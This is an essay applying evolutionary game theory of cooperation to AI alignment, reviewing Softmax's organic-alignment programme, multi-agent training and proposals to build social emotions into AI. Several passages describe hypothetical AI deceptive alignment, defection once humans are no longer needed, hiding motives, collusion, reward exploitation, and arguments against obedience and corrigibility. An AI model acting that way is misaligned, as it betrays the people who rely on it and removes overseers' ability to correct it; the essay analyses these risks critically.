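# What the evolution of cooperation suggests for instilling cooperative values in AI

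## How cooperation evolves among self-interested individuals

Biologists, economists and psychologists who study the evolution of cooperation try to explain how organisms that compete to reproduce come to help one another. Cooperation here means accepting a loss, or forgoing a gain, in a way that benefits someone else. The field matters to people who build and study artificial intelligence because natural selection, without aiming at kindness, produced people who help strangers, keep promises and care about fairness. Some researchers conclude that AI systems could acquire cooperative values in a similar way, through repeated dealings, reputation and selection in training. Others take the same history as a warning, since much evolved cooperation lasts only while the partner is useful. Both groups rely on the same theory, most of which can be stated as a few simple games and short inequalities.

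### The puzzle of the helper

Levin (2019), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, illustrates the puzzle with imaginary spiders that all gather food for a common pot. A mutant appears that eats from the pot but gathers nothing. Because it saves time and avoids risk, it has more offspring than its neighbours and passes the trait on. After enough generations, nobody gathers and the pot is empty. Every spider is worse off than its ancestors were, but selection can't prevent this because it has no foresight.

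The donation game is the simplest version of this problem. One player can help another at a cost c, giving the other a larger benefit b, with both measured in offspring or, in experiments, money. When two players each choose whether to help, they earn b − c each if both help and nothing if both refuse. If only one helps, the helper loses c and the other gains b. With b = 3 and c = 1, each player does better by 1 by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn 0 if they both refuse and 2 if they both help.

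A prisoner's dilemma is any two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. In Levin's version, each serves one year if both stay silent and two years if both betray, while a lone betrayer goes free and the silent partner serves three. The public goods game extends the problem to a group. In one example, four players can each put a dollar into a pot, which the experimenter doubles and shares equally among them. Each dollar returns only fifty cents to its contributor, so the selfish choice is to contribute nothing, although all four would double their money if they all contributed. Some bacteria face the same problem. They use resources to make chemicals that free up iron in the soil, and neighbours that make none of these chemicals take up the iron too.

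In a large population of helpers and defectors that mixes at random, if a fraction x helps, a helper earns bx − c on average and a defector earns bx. Defectors always earn c more, whatever the value of x, so helpers dwindle until none remain and the average payoff, x(b − c), falls to zero.

Yet helping is common. Lions hunt together, worker bees die defending the nest, and nearly all the cells in a human body leave no descendants in the next generation but serve the few that become sperm or eggs. So at least one assumption in the argument must be wrong in these cases. Either the players do not meet at random, or they can adjust their behavior depending on whom they meet.

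### Five routes to cooperation

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) reduces each of five explanations for cooperation to a single inequality based on the donation game.

| Route | Condition | Meaning of the symbols | With b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | r > c/b | r is relatedness, the chance that two individuals share a gene by descent | r above 1/3: full siblings (1/2) qualify, cousins (1/8) do not |
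| Direct reciprocity | w > c/b | w is the chance that the same two players meet for another round | w above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | q > c/b | q is the chance of knowing another player's reputation | q above 1/3 |
| Networks | b/c > k | k is the average number of neighbours each individual has | fewer than 3 neighbours |
| Group competition | b/c > 1 + n/m | n is the maximum size of a group, m the number of groups | n less than twice m |

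In each of these routes to cooperation, helpers receive help more often than they would by chance. Among kin, this happens because relatives share genes. A gene that disposes its carrier to help a sister will benefit a copy of itself half the time. In Levin's example, a trait leaves its bearer with two fewer offspring and a sibling with ten more. Because the sibling carries the gene only half the time, the ten count as five, and the gene has a net gain of three.

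A slime mould, *Dictyostelium discoideum*, provides good experimental evidence for this. Its cells live singly until food runs short, then gather into a stalk topped with spores, and about a fifth of them die to form the stalk. Levin describes an experiment in which biologists founded each new generation either from very few spores, which kept the cells closely related, or from a large mixed sample. After 31 rounds, the closely related lines had barely changed, but cheats had appeared in the mixed lines. Some of these cheats could no longer make a stalk at all, so they could reach the spore head only by exploiting cells that still made one.

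People and AI systems are not kin, so the natural starting point is direct reciprocity, which means helping those who have helped you. Suppose two players play the donation game, and after each round there is a probability w that they play another. They then play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. A reciprocator plays tit-for-tat, which means it helps in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. A defector never helps.

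Two reciprocators help each other in every round. Each earns b − c in the first round, the same again with probability w, again with probability w², and so on:

(b − c)(1 + w + w² + …) = (b − c)/(1 − w)

A defector who meets a reciprocator collects b in the first round. The reciprocator then stops helping, and neither earns anything more. So in a population of reciprocators a rare defector earns b once, and reciprocators do better than it does when

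(b − c)/(1 − w) > b

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives b − c > b − bw. The b on each side cancels, which leaves bw > c, or

w > c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, a reciprocator expects to earn 2/(1 − w) with another reciprocator, while a defector earns 3, so reciprocity does better when w, the probability of another round, exceeds one third. Changing only this probability can reverse which strategy earns more. At w = 1/2, the pair can expect two rounds, and a reciprocator earns 4 against the defector's 3. At w = 1/5, they can expect only 1.25 rounds, and a reciprocator earns 2.5, less than the defector.

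This condition is necessary but fairly weak. It covers when established reciprocators can keep out a rare defector, but not how reciprocators become established. A lone reciprocator among defectors loses 1 in the first round, gets nothing back, and does worse than everyone around it, so universal defection is also stable, however high w is. To outperform defectors, reciprocators must make up more than half the population at w = 1/2, but only about 6 per cent at w = 0.9.

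Tooby and Cosmides (1996), in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, propose a way around this barrier by dropping the assumption that helping must leave the helper worse off. Someone who knows the way back to camp loses almost nothing by letting a lost companion follow. If the companion rewards such acts, then when several actions suit the guide about equally well, the guide has a reason to pick the ones that also suit the companion. Since the rewarder benefits immediately, the arrangement can begin with a single individual.

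Nowak's derivation also ignores mistakes. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating. A more forgiving strategy does better by always returning help and overlooking a defection with probability 1 − c/b, or two times in three with the numbers above. In models with errors and a wider range of strategies, populations often cycle. Tit-for-tat displaces defectors, unconditional helpers gradually spread because nobody is exploiting them, and defectors then return to exploit the unconditional helpers.

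Indirect reciprocity relies on reputation rather than repeated meetings between the same two players. Players help everyone except those they know to be defectors. If q is the chance that a player knows another's reputation, a defector earns b(1 − q) on average, while a helper among helpers earns b − c. Helpers therefore do better when q > c/b. This simple version treats reputations as either good or bad and agreed on by everyone. Nowak noted that nobody had yet produced an exact analysis of the realistic case, where opinions come in degrees and differ between observers. Levin reports a field experiment, run with a utility company, in which making participation in a voluntary scheme to reduce blackouts visible to others tripled it, a larger effect than paying people had. But when many acts go unobserved, hypocrites can also prosper in models by helping in public and defecting in private.

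Networks and group competition need neither memory nor reputation. On a network, unconditional helpers survive by forming clusters in which they mostly help one another, and the fewer neighbours each has, the less help leaks out to defectors. Nowak derived the condition for large populations in which payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction and everyone has the same number of neighbours, though simulations suggest that it holds well on irregular networks too. In the model of group competition, defectors outbreed helpers inside every mixed group, but groups of helpers grow faster and split more often, and each split pushes some other group out of existence. Twenty groups of at most ten members need b/c above 1.5. Ten groups of fifty need it above 6, and migration between groups raises the bar further. (Some models of group conflict favour parochial altruism, which combines generosity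 to one's own group with hostility or indifference to outsiders.)

The routes are less separate than they appear in the table. With r = m/(m + n), the payoffs for group competition take the same form as those for kinship. Biologists have argued bitterly over which mathematics is more general. In 2010 Nowak and two colleagues criticized inclusive fitness, the theory behind the kinship rule, and nearly 140 researchers signed a reply. Human cooperative networks extend well beyond relatives, and reciprocity and reputation are about as important as kinship in shaping them, according to the literature reviewed in *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*.

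The evidence for reciprocity in other animals is much thinner. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, point out that the celebrated cases, such as blood-sharing among vampire bats and coalitions of male baboons, have all been questioned. They take the shortage of convincing examples after almost half a century of research as a sign that repeated games explain rather little, though they allow that a few newer cases look more promising. They think the models overlooked the obvious fact that animals can often switch partners.

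### Partner choice and biological markets

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players cannot switch partners. Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological Markets*, worked out what happens when they can, using an invented desert snake and an invented bird. The snake guards a nest but needs shade for her eggs, which a bird sharing the nest can provide with her tail. Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird, and six with a long-tailed bird. A bird that gets a place in a nest could raise six eggs of her own, but growing a short tail reduces that to five and growing a long one reduces it to three.

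If only one bird is available, the snake does best to accept it whatever its tail length, so the bird grows a short tail and nets five. If there are two birds, the snake will take the one with the longer tail. When both grow short tails, each has an even chance of getting the place and nets two on average. When only one grows a long tail, it gets the place and nets three, while the other loses one. So both grow long tails, and each nets zero on average. The birds are in a prisoner's dilemma with each other, and the snake benefits.

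In a biological market, individuals compete for partners by offering better terms. Noë and Hammerstein deliberately left cheating out of their 1994 model, but the later review explains how partner choice deals with it. A cheat loses its partner, so nobody has to make a sacrifice to punish it. The threat of desertion deters cheating, as the threat of retaliation does in a repeated game. Partner choice doesn't require great intelligence. The Hawaiian bobtail squid houses bacteria whose glow hides its silhouette from predators below, and it gets rid of individual bacteria that stay dark. On coral reefs, cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, their clients, but also occasionally bite healthy tissue. Hammerstein and Noë report that clients that can visit other cleaners get better service than clients that can reach only one.

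The cleaner fish also show that partner choice shifts the terms towards whoever has alternatives, which need not increase help overall. *Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps* describes a field experiment in which low-ranking females foraged less for their group once they had more options outside it. Switching partners can even favour cheats, who may exploit one partner after another and leave before any of them can respond. According to the review *Game theory in biology*, theorists have found that either better detection of cheats or a penalty for switching partners can remedy this. Competition for partners also rewards conspicuous generosity, which biologists call competitive altruism. Noë and Hammerstein assumed that nobody can seize what a partner has to offer or drive off rivals by force, so their results do not automatically extend to parties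 of very unequal power.

### Why a trait spread and how it works

These conditions all concern payoffs, not the mechanisms inside an individual that make it cooperate. Biologists distinguish the ultimate explanation of a behaviour, which is why selection favoured it, from the proximate explanation, which is the mechanism that produces it. Vromen (2017), in *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, cites the biologist Ernst Mayr's example of bird migration. The ultimate explanation is that ancestors that migrated left more descendants than those that stayed put. The proximate explanation is that a drop in temperature or shorter days trigger migration, which a bird can do without knowing how migrating affected its ancestors' breeding success.

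Genes that dispose people to make friends could also spread because friends help them in return, so that over a lifetime they receive more help than they give. Like the rule w > c/b, this explains behaviour by its net benefit to the individual. But someone who sits up all night with a sick friend feels affection and is not estimating w. Vromen criticizes researchers who treat reciprocity theory as if it implied a selfish motive. As an ultimate explanation, the theory is just as compatible with generosity, gratitude or moral anger as with shrewd calculation.

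Levin describes two models that offer one explanation of why selection might have favoured the feeling. Players can check how much they would give up by helping before they decide, and their partners can see whether they checked. A player who checks may be tempted to refuse when the stakes are high, so a player who helps without checking is a safer partner, and under some conditions selection favours not checking. The modellers suggest that this partly explains why people value friends who don't keep track of favours. The result depends on partners being able to observe how a player decided. If they can see only the help itself, they can't tell a careful calculator from a friend.

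Experiments suggest that people have motives beyond their own material gain. In a public goods experiment that Vromen discusses, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players pay to punish those who had contributed nothing, though the punishers got no material return. About 84 per cent of players punished at least once, and contributions rose, whereas they normally fall as such games go on. Economists call this kind of motive a social preference, meaning that an agent's own goals give weight to what others receive or do. However, brain scans in a later study suggested that people punish because it satisfies them, which is not quite concern for anyone else, and Levin warns that players in games like these may sometimes look generous because they have misunderstood the rules.

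The debate about AI centres on whether training would produce affection or calculation, which lead to the same behaviour as long as cooperation benefits the agent. Suppose that in the donation game, again with b = 3 and c = 1, w falls from 1/2 to 1/5 because one party no longer expects to need the other. A calculating agent stops helping. An agent with a social preference, which gives the other's benefit some weight s in its own goals, helps whenever sb > c. Here that means whenever s is above one third, regardless of w. An AI of that kind could have robust prosociality, meaning concern for others that holds even when nobody is watching, the other cannot return the help, and the AI would gain by defecting. An AI that had learned only to calculate would cooperate with people for as long as it needed them or expected to be caught, and its record until then might show no defections.

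Helpful behaviour does not necessarily come with concern for others. Tooby and Cosmides observe that a gazelle walking towards a hidden lion benefits the lion at great harm to itself, but nobody would call the gazelle generous. They argue that a theory of altruism needs to explain machinery organised to deliver benefits to others, and that such machinery is hard to evolve because there are vastly more ways to damage a complicated organism than to improve its functioning. They suspect that some adaptations for altruism may be as intricate as the eye. Human affection evolved under ancestral conditions, and the blackout experiment shows that it has not stopped people from caring whether they are being watched.

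### Training by reward compared with natural selection

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of mostly human writing. They usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task or answers a question and receives a numerical score, called the reward. The score may come from human raters, a second model that imitates such raters, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of software runs. An algorithm then adjusts the network's values to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward determines how the algorithm changes the model and is not a payment that the model can keep or spend.

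Like natural selection, reinforcement learning acts on behaviour and keeps whatever internal mechanisms produced it. A high score for a helpful answer might strengthen something like concern for the user, or it might strengthen skill at predicting what the scorer will reward. But selection changes the frequency of genes in a population over many generations, whereas reinforcement learning changes a single network directly, in steps that an algorithm computes to raise the score. Developers also choose what to reward and can change their minds during training, while nobody chose the conditions under which people evolved. A model in training has no relatives, and it has no partners who might leave it unless developers supply some. By the time it receives its first reward, it has already learned from a vast written record of how people treat their friends and how they cheat them.

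## The case for letting AI learn cooperation among other agents

Softmax, a research company run by Emmett Shear, wants to give AI models other agents to learn with, which they normally lack in training. Shear co-founded the streaming site Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI. He and his colleagues use multi-agent reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train several agents together, so that each learns among others that are also learning. They hope these agents will come to care about the groups they belong to, and eventually about groups that include people.

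### Organic alignment

In AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to do what its developers or users intend. Shear objects to this usage in *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, a Complex Systems podcast recorded in July 2025. He points out that a thing has to be aligned with something, just as it has to be connected to something. According to Softmax's mission statement, *Align to flourish*, individuals are aligned when they share fundamental goals. Softmax uses the term "organic alignment" for cases where individuals who depend on one another also adopt the flourishing of their group as a goal.

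A liver cell and a muscle cell do different work, but both serve the organism. Animals form packs and colonies, and people form families, guilds and nations, usually without noticing how complicated the process is. Softmax considers organic alignment the form of alignment that evolution has found most often, and infers that it arises from a general process researchers can study and reproduce.

But these examples may not share a cause. The cells of a body are nearly all copies of one original cell, so their relatedness is close to 1, and the kinship condition holds whenever help benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper. Cheats appeared among slime moulds once relatedness fell. People in a guild or a nation are mostly unrelated and rely on reciprocity and reputation. Softmax's theory requires interdependence to be enough without kinship, but its most impressive example, the body,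 has both.

According to Softmax, most AI companies align a system by controlling it, which means having it obey someone's intent or follow a set of rules. This works until the person or the rules are wrong, which Softmax thinks becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter. A weak assistant that follows a slightly mistaken rule might write a bad email, which somebody notices. A system that designs drugs or runs a power grid could apply the same rule in situations its writers never imagined, where nobody can check the result. Softmax calls control a "deceptive trap" because it works best when the AI is weak, which is when people need control least.

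Shear thinks successful control would be dangerous too. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, a conversation with Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, Shear says a powerful tool is bad if nobody can control it and also bad if somebody can, because most people aren't wise enough to be trusted with one. If the system is a being, he considers it slavery to steer it without letting it steer back. He thinks the only good outcome is a being that actually cares about people. a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares* (2025), a summary of the same conversation, adds that such an AI could refuse harmful requests.

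The most attractive claim in the organic alignment programme is that alignment should improve with intelligence. A smarter agent should be better at working out what its group needs and what its own part should be, so safety would grow with ability. The argument has a gap, because a smarter agent is also better at working out when it can cheat without being punished.

Shear separates the ability to pursue a goal from the choice of goal. He explains to Krier that someone who tells an AI to clean a room has given it only a description of a goal. The AI has to infer what the speaker meant, which requires understanding other minds, and then achieve it, which requires understanding the world. Shear defines technical alignment as the capacity to do both, whatever the goals are. A good con artist has the same capacity, so intelligence makes an agent better aligned only if the agent already wants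 to be aligned. Softmax relies on interdependence during training to produce that wish.

The last step is to scale up gradually. Softmax begins with simple agents in game-like worlds and aims first for small groups whose members learn to align with one another. If that succeeds, each group would act as a larger and more capable agent, and the behaviour of these larger agents would form the training environment for the next level. The company would repeat the cycle until its agents could align with humans. Learning in such a world is hard because an agent cannot memorize a solution when its best move depends on what the others do and they keep changing. Softmax thinks only a very general learning process, comparable to evolution or culture, can work under these conditions.

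*Alignment first, intelligence later*, an essay by a researcher whose work Softmax has funded, contrasts the sequence in its title with the usual one, in which a company builds a capable model and then tries to steer it. The essay reports that small agents in Softmax's simulations tend to settle into stable roles that support the group, but it gives no measurements. Even with measurements, stable roles would be weak evidence of shared goals, because agents that care only about their own reward will also specialize if doing so increases that reward.

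### Reinforcement learning from social evolution

*Red Button, Blue Button* (2026), by Yatharth Agarwal, who writes for Softmax, extends the argument to language models. Agarwal thinks current training gives models two ways of handling social problems, neither of them good enough. Human text and ratings give them what he calls cached social policies, ready-made rules such as protecting the vulnerable and not abandoning people who trusted you. These rules carry much accumulated experience, but they can be sentimental, easy to exploit or wrong for the problem. Training on maths and code teaches models to strip away the surface of a problem and calculate the best answer. When other people are involved, a model trained this way may treat their choices as fixed and calculate only which action has the best outcome, as Agarwal suspects some did when asked about a popular online poll. He considers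 such reasoning valid but "disastrously incomplete", because it ignores how a population comes to expect cooperation.

Agarwal bases his remedy on an analogy with programming. Language models learned to write some code by reading it, but they became far more reliable once developers rewarded them for programs that ran correctly. He expects the same of cooperation. In his view, a model that has read about bargaining, broken trust and public goods still needs to practise in environments where these things have consequences. He calls this reinforcement learning from social evolution.

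| Training | Where the score comes from | What it rewards | How a model could score well without the intended trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | People, or a model that imitates them | Answers that raters prefer | Flattery |
| Maths and code | An automatic check | Correct answers and working programs | Exploiting flaws in the check |
| Social evolution | Results among other learning agents | Cooperation that lasts when incentives change | Cooperating only where it pays |

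Agarwal describes the reward as being for reasoning well about other reasoners and finding ways to keep cooperating with them, but gives no formula, and what the agents learn depends on the formula. In a donation game, an agent can give its partner a benefit of b = 3 at a cost to itself of c = 1. If developers reward each agent for its own payoff, helping lowers its reward by 1, and it will learn to help only where the help is likely to be returned. If they reward each agent for the pair's total payoff, helping raises its reward by 2, so it will learn to help even a partner who can never repay. But then the developers have written the partner's welfare into the reward themselves, so they didn't need social evolution to discover it.

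Agarwal also lists the properties of a useful norm. Other agents can predict who will follow it, weaker agents can learn it, it survives small mistakes, it can change as the population learns, and it "does not require everyone to be a saint". The last property suits any society with mixed members, and it makes his proposal more realistic than hoping for nice models. It also means the training could succeed completely, by his own standard, with agents that cooperate because cooperating benefits them. The mission statement is more ambitious, since agents that share the goal of a group's flourishing would have a reason to help even when they gained nothing.

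By November 2026 Softmax had opened some of its environments to the public. *Train, eval, test, repeat* invites people and their coding agents to build players for ranked leagues of multiplayer games, as an alternative to the "static, single-player problem sets" on which AI systems now train. The company expects the skills that agents learn there, including cooperation and negotiation, to carry over into the real world. However, the leagues reward finishing above other players, so a high rank shows that an agent is effective at dealing with others, which may include outwitting them.

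Softmax continues to frame its work as a rival to control. Its *Essays and research* lists two essays that co-founder David Bloomin and Shear published in October 2026. *Origins of Trust* starts from the premise that every alignment plan ends with AI systems that people trust, and distinguishes two theories of where that trust comes from. *The Field of AI Alignment* surveys the main approaches, including what each assumes and where it is weakest.

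### Earlier arguments for training agents together

The idea that agents should learn among other agents is older than Softmax, and its earlier advocates had different aims. Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), were looking for a source of intelligence. A learner stops improving when it runs out of new problems, and designing harder ones by hand is slow, but other learners can supply them. When one agent finds a good strategy, its rivals have a new problem to solve, and their solution creates another for the first agent. Cooperation can also create new problems, since a group that punishes freeloaders must then settle who takes on the burden of punishing them. Softmax relies on this mechanism too, but it doesn't inherently favour kindness, because lying and lie detection can also improve in response to each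 other.

In a series of posts called *Shaping Safer Goals* (2020), Richard Ngo took seriously the possibility that general intelligence would emerge from this kind of training. He worried that competitive multi-agent environments might be both the easiest way to produce a highly capable agent and the most dangerous, since competition could favour goals such as gaining power over others. So he looked for changes to the training environment that would make the agents' goals safer. One was to select for obedience by having agents follow other agents' instructions, in the hope that they would later obey humans. Softmax is also interested in how an environment shapes goals, but it wants agents to join people as peers and regards obedience as part of the problem.

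Allan Dafoe and colleagues proposed a research field devoted to cooperation in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) and a commentary in *Nature* the following year. They focused on abilities such as understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments and building institutions. These abilities might help two companies' AI agents reach a bargain that both would otherwise have missed. The agents might also agree to fix prices at their customers' expense, and the 2020 paper discusses collusion as one possible harm of cooperative skill.

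Dafoe and colleagues mainly described cooperative capacity, the ability to find and keep arrangements that benefit those who take part. Cooperative values are concern for what happens to others. In the donation game, capacity helps an agent estimate w, the chance of another round, and show its partner that it will keep its word, but it does not change s, the weight the agent gives to its partner's benefit. Training among other agents will probably improve capacity, since agents that judge their partners well earn more. It is much less clear whether such training also raises s, and Softmax's case for safety depends on its doing so.

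### Objections to the programme

Some critics think Softmax is pursuing the wrong goal. In the comments on *Alignment first, intelligence later*, one reader wanted AI that follows a specification precisely and is corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it or shut it down, and did not see how simulated societies could produce that. Someone defending Softmax's view agreed that they couldn't and said this was intentional. The defender argued that any written specification of goodness is a simplified model and will fail in situations far from those its writers had in mind. Making the AI obey people instead, the defender said, only shifts the problem to the people giving the orders, because sooner or later someone will want something bad or give a careless order. The critic answered that an AI could endorse its values on reflection and still follow a specification and accept correction.

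That answer seems right but incomplete. Rules can fail in unfamiliar situations, which is a reason not to rely on them alone, but values learned in a simulated world may fail there too, and without corrigibility nobody could repair them. Agarwal does keep a form of corrigibility, since he wants an AI's values to stay open to revision by a changing network of people, institutions and successor agents. But if most members of that network were AI systems, they could revise the values in ways most people would reject. Krier shares Shear's view that nobody can settle morality once and for all, and he compares the alternative to liberal democracy, where people with different values argue and coexist. He is less sure what this would look like inside an AI system.

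Another objection is that, even if the analogy with biology holds, cooperation in biology sometimes fails. Patrick McKenzie, the host of Complex Systems, raised the example of cancer with Shear, since a cancerous cell multiplies at the expense of the body. A commenter on *Alignment first, intelligence later* cited Stalin and Mao, whom ordinary social life had produced, and compared them to deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and pursues its own aims once it is strong. Shear's account allows for such failures. He told Krier that alignment is a process that a family or a body has to keep rebuilding, and that it disappears if they stop. But this is reassuring only if the rest of the group can still contain a member that has gone wrong, and Stalin's contemporaries could not contain him.

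The commenter had found nothing by Softmax that mentioned these risks. Agarwal has since conceded that the record of cells, packs and human societies includes cancers, mass slavery, factory farming and the risk of nuclear war, which people have avoided partly by luck. He adds that AI agents in an arms race might learn to defect and hide their motives faster, and that their groups might become harder to steer. He answers that a world of many agents may be coming anyway, and that even a single dominant AI would have to deal with people, companies, governments and any agents it created. That is a good reason to study how agents behave in groups, but a much weaker reason to expect that training them in groups will make them care about us.

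The same commenter also worried that organically aligned AIs might come to see humans as parasites on the group. This is a central problem for the theory, because under Softmax's own definition, shared goals arise when agents depend on each other. Every agent in Softmax's simulations can have something to contribute, but in the real world AI systems may one day do nearly all the useful work. An agent that had learned to protect the health of the group could then conclude that people were a drain on it. The defender of Softmax's view said that only a model that sees itself as part of human civilization, and wants it to flourish, can be safe. Such an AI would not regard people as parasites, but the defender didn't explain how training in simulations without humans would produce one. Agarwal seems aware of the danger, since he ends his essay by warning that humans may someday be the vulnerable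 cooperators.

Agarwal hopes that reputation, audits and institutions will restrain a world of many AI agents. This can work only if attack is not much easier than defence. If cooperating costs an agent c = 1, gives its partner b = 3, and is followed by another round with probability w = 0.9, a lasting partnership is worth 20 to each side. A purely calculating agent will therefore attack its partner if it can seize more than 20 in one move and leave the partner unable to respond. Reputation can make attacks less worthwhile. If ten equally valuable partners would all desert an attacker, the attack has to bring in more than 200. But the ten can desert it only if they survive and know who was responsible, and a weapon that disabled all of them at once would remove the penalty. Agents with a real concern for one another might still not use such a weapon, but it would take only one agent without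 that concern to use it.

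## The case for building social emotions into AI

Softmax hopes that agents will come to care about one another by living together. Another group of researchers thinks designers should instead study the emotions evolution has already produced, such as guilt, sympathy, a dislike of unfairness and parental love, and build something similar into an AI directly. Biologists would call these emotions a proximate cause of cooperation, as distinct from its ultimate cause, the evolutionary pressures that Softmax wants to recreate. An AI with the right feelings, or with something that did the same job, could help people without expecting to deal with them again or worrying about its reputation.

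### Copying the mechanism

Cameron Berg, a researcher at the company AE Studio, notes that many safety plans rely on a human judge. In one, two AI systems debate a question and a person decides which has won. Few people would want a psychopath in that role, however clever. Berg concludes that these plans depend on the processes in most human brains that make people careful about the interests of others. He proposes that researchers describe those processes mathematically and run refined versions of them inside the AI, which might make the human judge unnecessary. He doubts that the core of these processes takes decades of social experience to develop, because young children and even chimpanzees help others who are struggling with a task.

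Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, has worked out the most detailed version of this idea. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The learning part, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge. The steering part, the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify in detail and that supply innate drives, such as the drive to avoid pain. These drives play the role of reward in reinforcement learning. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* similarly argues that AI research has largely mastered network designs and learning rules but has barely explored which signals a system should learn from.

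In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes suggests that a single circuit produces four kinds of social reward. The kind a person gets depends on whether they see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about them.

| | The other is thinking about you | The other is thinking about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Approval reward: it feels good when they like you or what you are doing | Sympathy reward: their pleasure feels good and their suffering feels bad |
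| Enemy | Provocation reward: picking a fight feels good | Schadenfreude reward: their suffering feels good |

The circuit is Byrnes's hypothesis, and nobody has yet identified the cells. But the hypothesis also explains how a feeling can outlast the situation that normally triggers it, which robust prosociality requires. In Byrnes's example, genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for the knowledge that one is hiding under the bed. If only the sight of the spider produced a penalty, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. They don't, so Byrnes infers that the reward system itself generalizes from seeing a spider to believing that one is near. In the same way, people can feel sympathy for a friend in another country, and pride or shame when they imagine what a friend would think of them.

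Ordinary reinforcement learning lacks this feature. Byrnes expects that a robot whose owner secretly pressed a reward button whenever it followed a rule would learn to want its owner to see it following rules. A person with approval reward can take pride in following the rule even when no one is watching.

### Sympathy's bad company

The obvious objection is that the same brains produce jealousy, tribal hatred and torture. Berg first answers that designers can pick the good algorithms and leave out the others, but he suspects this is too simple, because an AI able to love its neighbour might also be able to hate whoever killed the neighbour. His second answer is that people who complain about human morality are relying on it to do so, and the ability to criticize one's own values may be the most important thing to copy. Some people do use that ability well some of the time, but many people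 in slave-owning societies had a normal capacity for self-criticism and used it to find justifications for slavery.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes also favours copying only some human social drives. He would keep sympathy and approval and leave out the two rewards that concern enemies. This would remove spite but not indifference, because someone who feels bad at seeing a friend suffer can end the feeling either by helping or by looking away. In the donation game, helping costs c = 1, while looking away costs almost nothing. Byrnes thinks the real puzzle is why people ever choose to help. Part of his answer is that they like to think of themselves as compassionate, and another part is that anxiety keeps drawing their attention back to the suffering.

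Byrnes writes that people can also escape sympathy by thinking of the sufferer as unimportant, as an enemy, as a kind of automaton, or as someone who is really doing fine. He argues that people are motivated to believe these things because believing them brings relief. In humans, the weight s that an agent gives to another's benefit therefore varies. It shrinks when they stop paying attention and turns negative towards an enemy. An AI with copied sympathy might treat people the way most people treat bacteria, or make the opposite mistake and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

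Bias can also arise without emotion. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) simulated simple learning agents that belonged to two groups and played the donation game. The agents had no feelings, only reputations that a fixed social norm updated after each choice. Some norms judged behaviour towards one's own group differently from behaviour towards the other group, and the agents could learn to cooperate fairly or unfairly depending on the norm. When the larger group defected, the smaller one could not sustain cooperation even among its own members. Designers who removed spite from an AI would still have to worry about bias in the rules it uses to judge people.

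Even sympathy that works perfectly can be dangerous, because an AI that wanted only to maximize human pleasure might, as Byrnes puts it, strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin. In people, approval reward counters this by making them want to be the sort of person who respects others' wishes. But an AI that wants a particular person's approval will probably discover that seeming honest earns it as reliably as being honest, and is easier to learn. Byrnes therefore prefers to start from a love of understanding, which he thinks can grow into pride in telling the truth even when it is unwelcome. He calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". He expects this plan to fail, but favours it because the alternatives he can think of look worse.

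His proposal concerns a hypothetical AI that learns as the brain does, with a reward function that programmers write. He does not expect language models to become this kind of AI. Language models already seek approval and follow norms to some extent, presumably because they imitate people who do, and researchers disagree about whether these tendencies would last through much more training.

### Guilt and envy in a formula

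Economists have a simpler way to write a social emotion down. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt assumed that people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them more when they are the ones behind. For two players who receive x₁ and x₂, the first player's satisfaction is

U₁ = x₁ − α·max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β·max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

The weight α measures envy, or how much it hurts to have less than the other player. The weight β measures guilt, or how much it hurts to have more. Only one penalty can apply at a time. With more than two players, the formula averages the penalties over the others.

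Take a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 5 and its victim 0, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. A selfish player facing a cooperator defects, since 5 is more than 3. A player with guilt is 5 points ahead after exploiting its partner, so its satisfaction is 5 − 5β. Mutual cooperation leaves no gap, so it is still worth 3. Cooperation is therefore the better reply to a cooperator when

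3 > 5 − 5β, or β > 0.4

At β = 0.6, exploitation is worth only 2, so neither player wants to leave mutual cooperation. But mutual defection is stable too. A player who cooperates with a defector gets 0 minus 5α for envy, which is less than the 1 it would get by defecting. With guilt, a player's best choice therefore depends on how much it trusts its partner to cooperate. If β is 0.6 and there is no envy, it should cooperate if it thinks its partner is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. If α is also 0.6, it needs to be more than 80 per cent sure.

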